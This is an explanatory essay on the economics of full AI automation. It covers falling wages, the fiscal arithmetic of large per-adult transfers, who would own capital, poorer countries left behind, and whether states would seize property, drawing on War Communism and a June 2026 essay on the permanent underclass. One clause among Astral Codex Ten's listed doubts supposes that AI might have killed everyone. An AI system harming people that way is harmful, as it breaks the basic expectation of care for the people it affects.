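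$$\text{wage} = a\,A\,L^{a-1}K^{b}W^{c}$$

Because $a$ is less than 1, the wage falls as $L$ rises, just as the tenth person in a small kitchen adds less than the second. An AI that can do every job counts as extra labour, and its owner can copy it as fast as factories can make chips.

Suppose that $a$ is 0.6, $b$ is 0.35 and $c$ is 0.05, and that AI multiplies the workforce by 100 before anyone builds more factories or roads. Wages fall to 16 per cent of their old level, so a $60,000 job pays about $9,500. If the machines then build a hundred times as much capital, wages recover to 79 per cent of their old level. The remaining shortfall arises because the supply of land has not grown, and a 26 per cent improvement in technology would make up for it. Barnett accepts that AI would speed up both building and invention, and finds it plausible that wages will hold up or rise for many years.

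Barnett is more pessimistic about the long run, because technology cannot improve forever. Productivity growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about $10^{129}$, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows and AI workers keep multiplying, land and energy will limit output. Scarce farmland kept most people at subsistence before the Industrial Revolution, but hunger put a floor under wages, since workers who starved left fewer people competing for jobs. That floor disappears when AI can replace human workers. If running an AI costs $1 an hour, a person who can do only the same work will earn about $2,000 a year.

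How soon this happens depends on how scarce land is. Trammell puts the share of world income that goes to natural resources at about 5 per cent, the value of $c$ above. With that share and no new technology, labour and capital would both have to grow a millionfold to halve wages. But the formula holds land's share constant, and Trammell expects it to approach 100 per cent eventually, when machines fill the available space. An early collapse in wages is therefore likely only if AI spreads much faster than the factories, power lines and railways that make workers productive.

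Some economists reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning a task where they give up less by doing it than an AI would. An AI that could earn $50 an hour doing research might leave the filing to a person. Barnett agrees that such trades can be worthwhile, but points out that comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage. In the filing example, if another copy of the AI costs $1 an hour to run, nobody has to pay the person more than that.

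Barnett put the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about 1 in 3 by 2045 and 2 in 3 by 2125. Laws protecting human jobs, customers who prefer people, and distrust of AI managers could all keep wages up. Trammell also accepts that wages might be very high in absolute terms under full automation, even as their share of total income shrinks. *Life after work* therefore addresses a serious possibility, and its case for rising living standards would be easier to make if wages held up.

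### Rebuilding the $150,000

Barnett and colleagues call a tenfold rise in GDP a "very conservative" estimate of what full automation would do. They say that if American tax revenue rose in proportion, the government could close the funding gap in Social Security (the federal pension scheme), lower the retirement age to 18 and pay out an average of more than $150,000 per adult per year.

The inputs are public. American GDP was $30.76 trillion in 2025, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*, a page in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database. The Census Bureau's *Estimates of the Total Resident Population* put the number of adults at 269.8 million. The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares budget figures for Congress, supplies the rest. In CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), federal revenue for 2025 is 17.2 per cent of GDP and spending is $7.01 trillion,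 of which $1.575 trillion went on Social Security. That leaves $5.435 trillion for everything else. The yearly payment to each adult is then

$$P = \frac{t\,g\,Y - S}{N}$$

where $Y$ is today's GDP, $g$ is how many times larger it becomes, $t$ is the share the federal government collects, $S$ is its other spending and $N$ is the number of adults. With a tenfold rise, revenue is $52.9 trillion. After paying for its other spending at today's level, the government has $47.5 trillion left, or $176,000 per adult. So the arithmetic is sound, and the essay's figure even leaves some room.

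Paying each adult $150,000 would require the rest of the government to stay about the same size while the economy grows tenfold. Social Security spending now equals 30 per cent of federal revenue, and these payments would take about 76 per cent. If Social Security grew tenfold, it would pay about $58,000 per adult. If all other spending also grew tenfold, it would cost $54.4 trillion, more than all federal revenue, because the government already borrows to cover its bills. Automation would make many public services cheaper. But CBO reports that the major health programmes took 6 per cent of GDP in 2025, against an average of 3.5 per cent over the past fifty years, so voters may want much more health care as they get richer.

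Tax revenue may not keep up with GDP either. Payroll taxes supply a third of federal revenue, and individual income taxes, which fall largely on wages, supply half. If payroll taxes disappeared and every other tax kept pace with the economy, the payment would drop from $176,000 to about $110,000. If half of the income tax disappeared too, the payment would be about $60,000. Taxes on higher profits would recover some of the loss, but Congress would probably have to tax capital more heavily for revenue to keep pace with GDP.

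The table gives the payment for different combinations of growth and tax take, with other federal spending fixed at today's level.

| GDP compared with 2025 | Federal take of 10% | Federal take of 17.2% (as now) | Federal take of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | $2,700 | $19,000 | $48,000 |
| 3 times | $14,000 | $39,000 | $82,000 |
| 10 times | $94,000 | $176,000 | $322,000 |
| 30 times | $322,000 | $568,000 | $1,006,000 |

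A federal take of 30 per cent would be high for the United States, where all levels of government together collected 25.2 per cent of GDP in 2023, according to OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2024* (2024), but not for Denmark, which collected 45.2 per cent in 2024.

Growth and its timing matter even more than the tax rate. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent after inflation in the third quarter of 2026, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). At that rate, the economy would take 55 years to grow tenfold, compared with nine years at 30 per cent.

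Barnett and colleagues argue that machines cannot take most jobs without an enormous rise in output, because they would do the existing work and more of them could then be built. That seems right in the long run, but the job losses could come before most of the growth. A company will replace a $60,000 worker with a machine that costs $57,000, so the worker loses the whole wage while the company saves only $3,000. The large gains come when firms build many more machines, which takes chips, power stations and permits. Until then, the government might have to support millions of people with an economy nearer the top row of the table than the third.

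### What the money would buy

A payment of $150,000 may buy less than it seems to. Economists adjust GDP for the average price of everything a country makes, including chips and robots that households never buy, so the cost of living could rise while that average stayed flat.

Suppose someone spends $60,000 a year now, $20,000 of it on housing, and has $150,000 a year to spend after the boom. Her other purchases then cost a tenth as much, or $4,000. If her rent has not changed, her old way of life costs $24,000 and she is rich. If her rent has risen tenfold, the same life costs $204,000 and she has to move. She can keep her home as long as the rent rises no more than about sevenfold.

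A tenfold rise in rents is plausible. If natural resources keep their 5 per cent share of income while the economy grows tenfold, total payments for them also grow tenfold, but the supply of land stays the same. The increase would be uneven. Trammell notes that the price of the median American house, $411,000, buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. There is plenty of land to live on, and people in cities pay mostly to be near jobs and other people. Someone without a job can leave an expensive city more easily than someone who commutes. Higher land prices would therefore mainly hurt people who want to stay in sought-after places, at least until solar farms and data centres compete for ordinary land. In Barnett's long-run scenario, this happens, and AI systems bid up the price of land until food becomes expensive.

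### Three households in one boom

Three hypothetical Americans each earn $60,000 today. The first has $300,000 in an index fund, which holds shares in every large listed company. The second owns a median-priced house with no mortgage but has no savings. The third rents and owns nothing. GDP then grows tenfold, and their wages fall to nearly zero.

The fund owner receives $12,000 a year in dividends today if her fund pays out 4 per cent. If dividends grow as fast as the economy, she will receive $120,000, well above her present total income of $72,000. Whether they grow that fast depends on markets. Trammell expects the dividends of index funds to rise, but thinks that newer private companies, which small investors cannot buy into, will probably gain more. If her dividends only triple, she will have $36,000, half her present income. Politics affects her mainly through taxes on dividends and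 whether courts are willing to enforce her claim.

Barnett and colleagues say that even a small amount of capital will probably pay for a comfortable retirement. On the same assumptions, a person would need $100,000 in the fund before a tenfold boom to get $40,000 a year afterwards. A person with $10,000 would get $4,000 a year. By Trammell's figures, 42 per cent of Americans own no shares.

The homeowner has somewhere to live but no cash for food, repairs or property tax. Trammell doubts that an ordinary house will gain much value, since robot factories have no use for it. If the owner sells for $411,000 before the boom, puts the money in the same fund and rents, the fund will pay him about $164,000 a year afterwards. If he waits until share prices have risen tenfold and sells the house for the same price, the fund will pay him $16,400 a year. Trammell mentions that share prices could fall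 even as dividends rise, which would help late buyers. A homeowner with a mortgage is in more danger. Without wages he misses his payments, and the bank takes the house through an ordinary court, with everyone's property rights intact. Only a legislature could stop that, by delaying repossessions or by giving him an income.

No market step helps the renter, because she has no income and could not buy anything even if prices fell by 90 per cent. Barnett and colleagues concede that people in her position may lead dreary lives "and perhaps even starve". They think the risk is small for citizens of rich democracies, because redistribution has grown for a century and the wealthy have failed to stop it. Her whole income would depend on whether voters could keep securing redistribution against the opposition of the wealthy. About a quarter of Americans similarly lack wealth.

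| | Income today | After the boom, no new transfers | With $150,000 for every adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund owner | $72,000 | $120,000, or $36,000 if dividends only triple | $270,000, or $186,000 |
| Homeowner | $60,000 and a house | A house | $150,000 and a house |
| Renter | $60,000 | Nothing | $150,000 |

These figures are before tax, and some of the tax that pays for the transfers would come from the fund owner.

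All three are much richer in the last column, but their incomes have fallen relative to the average. American GDP per adult is about $114,000 today and would be $1.14 million after the boom. The renter's income drops from 53 per cent of that average to 13 per cent. If the fund owner's dividends grow tenfold, her income rises by two thirds even without a transfer, but it falls from 63 per cent of the average to 11 per cent. Barnett and colleagues concede that the new wealth would be unequal, but their claim is about living standards, while Trammell is concerned mainly with shares of the total. The two essays therefore mostly do not contradict each other, and a reader who cites one against the other has usually switched measures.

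### People outside the rich democracies

The reassurance in *Life after work* about people without capital applies to citizens of rich democracies, but only about one person in six lives in a high-income country. The claim that "most people" would gain therefore needs separate support for the rest of the world.

Poor countries have, on average, grown faster than rich ones for about 75 years. This catch-up growth happened because they had many workers with little equipment, so importing machines and know-how raised output quickly. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 2021 that catch-up growth would end once capital could easily replace labour, as Trammell explains. For example, a clothing company might build a factory in a poor country because a worker there costs $3,000 a year instead of $40,000. If a robot could do the job for $2,000 a year anywhere, the company could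 build next to its customers.

To a first approximation, Trammell says, incomes per person would then stay in proportion to the capital each country started with. Suppose one country has $300,000 of capital per person and another has $15,000. If both grow tenfold, people in the second country are far better off than before, but the ratio is still 20 to 1, and the poorer country has lost its usual way of narrowing the gap. Natural resources would help some countries. American companies are already building data centres in the Gulf states because of their oil. But resources earn about 5 per cent of world income, which is too little to enrich many countries, and foreigners own a large share of them, about half in South Africa.

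Transfers are also much harder to pay for in poor countries. Governments of low-income countries collected about 13 per cent of GDP in tax in 2023, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue context*. If output in a country that produces $1,000 per person grew tenfold, taxes at that rate would raise $1,300 per person, which would also have to cover schools, hospitals and police. Even that growth is uncertain, and if foreign companies own the robots, GDP can rise while most of the profit leaves the country.

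Richer countries could also fall behind if they do not build the most advanced AI themselves. In the Asterisk essay *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht counts 193 countries without a leading AI developer to tax and regulate. French or Brazilian workers who lose their jobs to American AI systems cannot vote, as American workers can, for a government that taxes the AI companies.

Access to the systems is uncertain too. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to a limited group that initially included no company or government outside the United States, and the US government intervened when Anthropic planned to add more users. By late May, a handful of American firms had gained a two-month head start with the most capable model. Leicht fears that delays like this will compound.

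If the leading economy grows by 25 per cent a year and another follows exactly two months behind, the follower is always about 4 per cent poorer, because a fixed delay does not compound by itself. A country ends up on the periphery only if it grows more slowly. If two countries start level and one grows by 3 per cent a year while the other grows by 25 per cent, after ten years the slower one is 34 per cent richer than before but only a seventh as rich as the other.

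Leicht gives two main reasons to expect slower growth. In finance and cybersecurity, a slightly weaker AI may be worth little because it loses to a stronger one. Governments may also slow growth further by shutting out American AI to protect their own developers. Other domestic firms would then pay more for worse tools and lose customers abroad, which would create pressure to protect them too. Japan and South Korea once protected young industries and later opened up successfully, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world at the time.

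Leicht concedes that countries on the periphery would still become healthier and richer by today's standards, and that some benefits would reach them through trade. Leicht also assumes that AI keeps advancing quickly and that American developers collect most of the profits.

Some countries have something to bargain with. They can offer sites and electricity for American data centres in return for guaranteed access to the AI that runs there. The Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips, South Korea makes memory and Taiwan makes the chips themselves. Germany and Japan have manufacturing skills that AI developers will need to turn designs into robots or medicines. Leicht does not expect any of these advantages to be permanent, but they could give these countries more time and a share of the early profits. A poor country whose main export has been cheap labour has much less to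 offer. Cheaper goods would not help its people much unless they had an income from somewhere, such as foreign aid, their own land or a stake in companies abroad.

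## Estimating who would own the capital

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that unless governments tax capital heavily, nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who are richest when full automation arrives, or to their heirs, and mostly to those among them who save the most. For this to happen, capital has to take nearly all income and the gap between large and small owners has to keep widening, and either condition could fail even if the other held.

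### Why accumulation used to correct itself

Piketty argued in 2013 that the rich grow richer relative to everyone else because they save more and earn higher returns, until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts the process. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because as the rich accumulate capital, each new piece earns less and labour, now the scarce input, earns more. A worker with two hands, for example, has little use for a third hammer. They compare capital to water in a desert where a few people own all the oases. One owner who digs a new oasis earns more. But if all of them dig until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls by more than the quantity has risen, and together they earn less.

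The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms swap one input for another when relative prices change. If wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 20 per cent more machines per worker, σ is about 2. If they use only 5 per cent more, σ is about 0.5. A common formula for output with a constant σ is

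$$Y=\left(\alpha K^{\rho}+(1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

where $K$ is capital, $L$ is labour and $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1. If each input earns what its last unit adds to output, then

$$\frac{\text{capital income}}{\text{labour income}}=\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$$

More capital per worker lowers the capital share when σ is below 1, because the exponent is negative, and raises it when σ is above 1, where capital and labour are gross substitutes. Suppose capital starts with a third of all income, so the ratio of capital income to labour income is 0.5, and capital per worker then rises a hundredfold. With σ = 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio falls to 0.005 and the capital share to about 0.5 per cent. With σ = 2, the exponent is one half, so the ratio rises to 5 and the capital share to about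 83 per cent.

| σ | Capital share afterwards | Total capital income, compared with before | Wage, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.02 times | 2.2 times |
| 1 | 33% | 4.6 times | 4.6 times |
| 2 | 83% | 40 times | 4 times |

When capital grows a hundredfold, its owners earn about 2 per cent of what they used to if σ = 0.5. If σ = 2, workers' share of income drops from 67 to 17 per cent, but the wage quadruples.

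Most evidence puts σ below 1 in the past. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that strongly supports this for the United States. They add that inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which suggests that labour was the bottleneck. If machines could already have replaced workers easily, each advance in technology could have raised the growth rate permanently, but the leading economies have grown at a fairly steady pace for centuries. Piketty's contrary evidence came from Britain and France in the mid-twentieth century, when capital's share of income dipped even though capital was scarcer than before or since. Both countries regulated capital unusually heavily at the time, which may explain the dip.

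### How far the capital share would rise

Full automation removes the correction, because robots can be useful without human labour. No past wave of machinery has tested this. In Patel's June 2026 interview with him and the economist Alex Imas, Trammell said that capital earns only about half the value of American computers and electronics, counting the work along the whole supply chain. People still mine the ore, build the factories and repair the tools. When machines can do all of that too, capital's share of the price can reach 100 per cent.

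Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds it plausible that AI will raise the capital share but objects that the share need not approach 100 per cent and could, for example, rise from 30 to 70 per cent and stay there. For labour's share to vanish while people can still earn something, capital has to accumulate forever. People will keep adding to it only if the newest machine earns enough to cover its loss of value plus a reward for waiting, which Albrecht puts at 3 to 5 per cent a year.

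The formula above shows what is at stake. With σ above 1, the return on capital falls as capital accumulates, but never below a floor of

$$r_{\min}=r_0\,\alpha^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

where $r_0$ is the starting return and $\alpha$ is now the starting capital share. With a starting share of one third and σ = 2, the floor is a third of the starting return. Suppose machines return 15 per cent a year at first, lose 5 per cent of their value a year, and have to pay savers 3 per cent. The floor is 5 per cent and the hurdle is 8 per cent. Saving stops adding to the capital stock once capital per worker has grown about elevenfold, and the capital share settles at about 62 per cent. But if better technology doubles the return at every level of capital, the floor rises to 10 per cent. That clears the hurdle, so capital grows without limit and the capital share heads for 100 per cent.

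Faster progress also raises the hurdle, because it makes existing machines obsolete sooner. Albrecht thinks advanced AI hardware could lose 30 per cent of its value each year, and Trammell and Patel cite the same figure for the processors that run AI. That rate would raise the hurdle from 8 per cent to 33 per cent. Robots that build robots would lower it, though, by making new machines cheaper. Albrecht does not claim to know which effect would be larger, and nobody has measured how easily future AI could replace labour across a whole economy. The objection weakens the claim that capital would take all income, but it does much less to weaken the claim that ownership would matter far more than it does now, since even a capital share of 70 per cent would be about double the historical norm.

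### What people would still pay people for

*AI and the Human Condition*, a Stratechery essay by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, doubts that people would run out of work. The share of Americans working in farming fell from 81 per cent in 1810 to 1 per cent two centuries later, but the rest had found new and better-paid jobs that no one in 1810 could have imagined. This precedent is not conclusive, because people who left the farms went into work that machines could not do. The essay's other argument, which would apply even under full automation, is that people want other people as lovers, hosts and artists, so they would pay for human work because a human did it.

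Trammell had reached for the same idea himself and worked out how powerful it could be. Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, imagines a consumer whose satisfaction from machine-made goods $K$ and human work $L$ is

$$u=10\,(1-e^{-K})+(1-e^{-L})$$

Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human work at most 1, so this consumer could live well without any human work. But the supply of machine-made goods keeps growing, while the supply of human work does not. If $L$ stays at 1 and prices reflect the value to the consumer of the last unit of each, human work gets 9 per cent of spending when $K$ is 1. Its share rises to 52 per cent when $K$ is 5 and nearly 99 per cent when $K$ is 10, because another robot-made chair is by then worth almost nothing. Even a mild taste for human performers could therefore keep labour's share high.

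Trammell still expects labour's share to fall towards zero. Beaches, minerals and patented products are scarce as well as human work, and people and governments would keep trying to outspend their rivals on armies and lawyers. Enjoying human work also takes time. Someone who prefers driverless taxis will not choose a human driver even for free, and people who spend an evening at a concert miss the machine-made entertainment they could have enjoyed instead.

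His main reason is that machines would keep inventing new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their money on singers. Today people spend almost nothing on singers, because they can buy cars and smartphones. Nobody else can make Coca-Cola's original drink, but its share of American soda sales fell from more than half in 1940 to less than a fifth today because rivals developed so many other sodas.

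In *What will be scarce?* (April 2026), Imas puts more weight on how people's spending changes as they get richer. About 40 per cent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 per cent do now. Economists who studied such shifts found that rising incomes explain over three quarters of them and falling prices about a quarter. Imas expects spending to move next towards what he calls the relational sector, where the human is part of what the customer pays for, as in nursing, teaching, therapy, hospitality and the arts. Starbucks, for example, could have automated its cafes years ago. It tried running them with fewer staff, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store.

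In an experiment that Imas ran with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44 per cent, but that of an AI-made print by only 21 per cent. Imas thinks buyers see anything made by AI as easy to reproduce, however few copies the seller promises. The result suggests that human work would keep some of its value even if machines could imitate it perfectly. But it provides little evidence of how much of an economy such work could support, because a buyer can prefer human art and still spend most of her money on other things.

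Imas makes a narrower claim than Stratechery. He accepts that labour's overall share may shrink, and argues only that relational work will remain a substantial part of rich economies. The sectors he has in mind employ nearly 50 million Americans. Trammell replied in a comment that today's rich may be a poor guide to the future. He wrote that the rich spend more on human service than the poor do, and seem to have done so since the Dark Ages, but that people are now hundreds of times richer than they were then and still spend almost nothing on human performers. Imas granted that AI would do more than make a fixed set of goods cheaper.

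The disagreement is about whether machines can invent attractive new products faster than people's taste for human company grows. Imas told Patel that economists lack the data to say, because no one has measured, job by job, what customers would pay to keep a person involved. If the relational sector grows, it may not spread income evenly. Asterisk's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* points out that people would presumably get relational jobs through their relationships.

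The tastes of a few very rich people could also outweigh everyone else's. In the interview, Trammell compared someone satisfied once she has enough machine-made goods with someone who always wants more capital. The second saves more, so in the long run she owns most of the wealth and the economy produces what she wants. Patel's example was Mark Zuckerberg, who hires martial arts instructors but keeps most of his wealth in Meta, which spends it on data centres. Imas answered that tycoons have usually ended up spending their money, for example on libraries, and that they would spend more if returns fell. Trammell thought that some people have always wanted to accumulate wealth without limit, but that their children and foundations dispersed what they left.

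### Who holds the capital now

Capital is much more concentrated than income. The Gini coefficient of American incomes before redistribution is 0.42, and Trammell and Patel put that of wealth at 0.75. They first gave 0.83, from a 2023 report by the bank UBS, and corrected it after UBS took that report offline. Fortune (2026) gives 0.77, the sixth highest in the world, from UBS's latest report.

If everyone held the same mix of assets and all income came from capital, the Gini coefficient of income would rise from 0.42 to about that of wealth. According to the latest UBS figures, mean wealth per American adult is $696,277 and the median is $68,998. If income were proportional to wealth, the median adult would therefore receive about a tenth of the mean income.

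However, people hold different mixes of assets. The poorest half of Americans have about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes. Company shares are more likely than houses to gain from automation, and the Gini coefficient for their ownership is probably well over 0.9. *58% of Americans Own Stocks* (Beren, 2026) reports that the proportion of American families with stock, counting retirement accounts, rose from 53 to 58 per cent between 2019 and 2022.

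Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) puts American households' stock portfolios at $67.77 trillion at the end of 2025. The rough estimates below divide that total according to the ownership shares that Trammell and Patel give for 2023.

| Group of Americans, by wealth | Share of household stock | Average per adult |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | $13.6 million |
| Next 9% | 39% | $1.1 million |
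| Next 40% | 6% | $38,000 |
| Poorest 50% | 1% | $5,000 |

At a 4 per cent dividend yield, the average adult in the poorest half gets $200 a year from shares. If dividends grew tenfold, she would get $2,000, and the average adult in the richest 1 per cent would get $5.4 million.

### Saving, returns and risk

Trammell and Patel first consider a world where everyone pays the same tax rate, saves the same share of income, earns the same return and suffers no sudden losses. Income inequality would then settle at a high level, perhaps a Gini coefficient of 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Inequality would keep rising past that settled level if some people persistently saved more than others or earned higher returns.

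A fortune that earns a return $r$, of which its owner saves a share $s$, grows like this:

$$W_t=W_0\,(1+sr)^t$$

Suppose two families each start with $1 million and earn a return of 20 per cent a year. If one saves 90 per cent of its income and the other saves 70 per cent, their fortunes grow by 18 and 14 per cent a year. After 50 years the first family has about $3.9 billion, 5.6 times the second's roughly $700 million. After about 133 years, the first owns 99 per cent of their combined wealth.

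High returns make this gap grow fast. At a return of 5 per cent, the same two saving rates produce a gap of only 1.6 times in 50 years. In an economy that still needs workers, the families' saving would also push the return down and wages up. Under full automation, their saving would not lower the return, at least until land or energy runs short.

Differences in returns compound in the same way. If both families save 80 per cent but one earns 22 per cent and the other 20, the first is twice as rich after 50 years. Rich investors often earn higher returns. Piketty found that from 1980 to 2010 the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns, which he attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments.

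Many of the fastest-growing firms are also private, so their shares do not trade on a public exchange. Founders, early employees and large investors can own them, but most savers cannot buy shares until the firms go public. Private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent today. Trammell and Patel expect this privatisation of returns to continue, because more and more of a firm's value lies in secret technology. Small investors cannot inspect that technology, so they will pay less for a share than large investors who can. A firm also has less reason to go public if the public has little money to invest.

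By the time of Patel's interview, Trammell was more hopeful. He pointed out that private firms are still well under a fifth of the total and guessed that owning a slice of the whole economy would get easier, partly because AI could cut the cost of public companies' required disclosures. He also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to go public soon. Patel was less sure that index funds would be enough. He noted that a small part of the economy of a century ago accounts for most of the value created now, and that an heir who hadn't invested in that part would have fallen behind. A fund of today's listed companies could similarly miss new kinds of capital.

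Imas thought much would depend on whether AI turned out more like electricity or social media. Most of the gains from electricity went to the businesses that used it, while the platforms kept most of the gains from social media. If AI is like electricity, an ordinary index fund would capture much of the benefit, because every listed company would be using AI.

How much risk people take also matters. Suppose an investment doubles or halves each year with equal probability. An investor who puts everything into it and has 25 good years and 25 bad ones ends up where she began, because each halving cancels a doubling. Another investor keeps half her wealth in cash and restores that split every year. A good year adds 50 per cent to her wealth and a bad year takes away 25 per cent, so one of each leaves her 12.5 per cent richer. After the same 50 years she has 19 times what she started with.

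The Kelly rule gives the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run, which in this example is exactly half. Trammell and Patel explain that if people save equally and can make the same investments, those who roughly follow the rule will almost certainly own nearly everything eventually. They do not claim that everyone should follow it. A person who dislikes risk could reasonably stake less, but her heirs' share of the world's wealth would shrink.

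### Heirs and upstarts

Young people today can build wealth by saving from their wages. Without wages, a child's wealth would depend on how much her parents have per child and how much of it they pass on. If her parents spend the family fortune, Trammell and Patel think neither she nor her descendants could rebuild it. They expect rich families to respond by putting more money in trusts that heirs cannot quickly spend. Charitable foundations could also grow, because although American law generally requires them to spend at least 5 per cent of their assets a year, a foundation that earns 20 per cent and spends 5 still grows by 15 per cent.

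New fortunes have usually kept old ones from dominating, because talent has been hard to buy. The space company Blue Origin started two years before its rival SpaceX and had much more money for most of its history, but SpaceX's engineers achieved far more. But anyone who can pay for the computers could run another copy of an AI engineer. An essay on AI and ambition on the blog No Set Gauge concluded that founding a business would stop being a way to move up in society, and that people's positions would depend on what their families owned when AI took over.

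*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander's January 2025 reply on his blog Astral Codex Ten, restates the argument in terms of returns. If AI gives everyone equally good investment advice, everyone earns about the same rate of return, and shares of wealth stay fixed. Trammell and Patel forecast more inequality, because families who save more would gain a larger share even if returns were equal.

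Astral Codex Ten then lists eight reasons for doubt. Several are that property might no longer exist, for example because AI had killed everyone or a benevolent AI had made everyone's wealth equal. Others apply even if property survives. Governments could tax wealth enough that fortunes grew more slowly than the economy, which Astral Codex Ten considers fairly likely. People might also live in virtual worlds or have so much that only prestige goods remained scarce, and inequality would then continue but matter less.

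Large families could break up fortunes as well. If a tycoon has four children and each of them has four, every grandchild gets a sixteenth. High returns would not restore each heir's share of total wealth, because everyone else's wealth would be growing too. But a family that saves 90 per cent while others save 70 would quadruple its wealth relative to theirs in about 40 years. If each generation lasts 40 years and the other families' fortunes pass undivided, that gain would roughly offset division among four children. Astral Codex Ten also observes that some plutocrats would have fewer children, so division among heirs would break up only some fortunes.

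Age might divide people more than class does. An Astral Codex Ten example assumes a basic income of $50,000 a year and a return of 1,000 times in the first year. Someone who invests half of her first payment has $25 million at the start of the second year, while a friend who spends it all has only the next $50,000. Neither will catch a billionaire, but people alive in the early years could be far richer than anyone born later. Such a return is hardly a forecast, but the example shows how a short period of very high returns could make when people start receiving money matter more than how much they receive.

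### Who would pay a tax on capital

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital. Albrecht argues that during the transition, while people still earn wages, workers could end up paying for it.

Suppose savers require a return of 5 per cent a year after tax, capital earns a third of all income, σ is 1, and capital doesn't wear out or become obsolete. An economy produces $100, of which workers get $66.70. The government then taxes capital income at 50 per cent. Savers now need 10 per cent before tax, so they let the capital stock shrink to about 35 per cent of its old size, where it is scarce enough to earn that return. Output falls to $70.70 and wages to $47.10. The tax raises $11.80, and even if workers receive all of it, they have only $58.90. A worldwide tax would stop owners from moving capital abroad, but they could still save less. The easier it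 is to replace workers with machines, the more the capital stock shrinks.

This result assumes that savers stop accumulating capital when the return drops below 5 per cent. Rich people who want ever more capital for its own sake might go on saving at 2 per cent, in which case more of the tax would fall on them. The same tax could also make workers poorer in the early years of automation, while its revenue could become most people's main source of income later. Near full automation, wages are a small part of income, so workers have little to lose from lower wages and much to gain from the revenue, although Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth.

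## Judging whether a government would gain by seizing property

Even a very high tax on capital leaves owners with their title, but a government could instead seize data centres, robots and company shares without compensation. The classical reason to expect restraint is that seizure discourages the remaining owners from producing and investing. A farmer who expects soldiers to take the harvest sows only what the family can eat or hide, and an investor who has seen a neighbour lose a factory builds the next one abroad. In 1993 the economist Mancur Olson compared a bandit passing through a village, who takes everything, with one who settles there and takes only a part each year so that the villagers keep producing. If machines did all the work, the settled bandit might no longer have this reason to hold back.

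### War Communism

Russia's Bolshevik government carried out one of the largest seizures of property in history, under policies that Lenin later called war communism. It nationalised the banks in January 1918, made foreign trade and the food trade state monopolies in April, and took over large-scale industry in June. Its brigades began taking grain from the villages early that summer. By November 1920 state ownership extended to workshops with one or two workers.

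*Russia's Home Front, 1914-1922* (Harrison and Markevich, 2012) estimates output in these years for the territory that became the Soviet Union, with 1913 output set at 100.

| | 1917 | 1918 | 1919 | 1920 | 1921 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National income | 82 | 50 | 43 | 42 | 38 |
| Large-scale industry | 73 | 31 | 17 | 17 | 16 |
| Small-scale industry | 78 | 74 | 49 | 44 | 49 |
| Agriculture | 80 | 61 | 53 | 50 | 45 |

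Russia was also fighting a civil war, which would have lowered output under any policy. But output fell fastest in 1918, before the heaviest fighting. Large factories lost more than half their output that year, while small workshops, most of them still privately owned, lost about 5 per cent. Between 1917 and 1919, peasants cut the area they sowed by a fifth in provinces where armies fought and by 12 per cent in provinces without fighting.

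Harrison and Markevich think confiscation and rule by decree were probably the first cause of the collapse, though they say there is still no definitive study. The comparison between factories and workshops is suggestive but imperfect, because large factories had grown by filling war orders and depended more on the railways, which were also failing. The historian Lars Lih points out that peasants already had little reason to grow a surplus, because the towns had almost nothing to sell them.

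Seizure did damage in several ways. The state paid far less than the market price for grain, so peasants grew less of it. Factory owners and managers fled, and the committees that replaced them set production quotas that worked poorly. The government also gained little from what it confiscated. Peasant communities kept most of the landed estates, and the contents of the banks added little to the budget. In March 1921, facing famine and revolts, the government gave up requisitioning and began to allow private trade. By 1926, total output had nearly returned to its prewar level.

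### Owners nobody needs

Borretti's *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, a June 2026 blog essay, argues that advanced AI would remove this restraint on governments. The "permanent underclass" refers to the idea, popular among people who work in technology, that once AI does all the work, nobody without capital will be able to rise, so one should get rich first. Borretti thinks the rich would not be safe either.

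The argument assumes full automation, in which AI systems run the factories, mines and transport companies and trade with one another. The state keeps the peace and enforces property rights, and a small group of people own the companies. Such people used to be useful because they managed businesses and, in earlier centuries, supplied armies with officers. In this scenario, machines do all of that, and the state can ask the AIs directly when it wants something made.

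Then a war breaks out, and the state asks for the owners' planes and factories. The owners refuse and go to court. They have no army, and their wealth consists of documents that the state enforces, so the state arrests them and transfers their shares to itself. The next morning, generals and members of Congress sit on the board of the arms maker Raytheon. The AI that runs the company is aligned, so it obeys the new board and goes back to building missiles. Borretti makes the same point about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has no army either.

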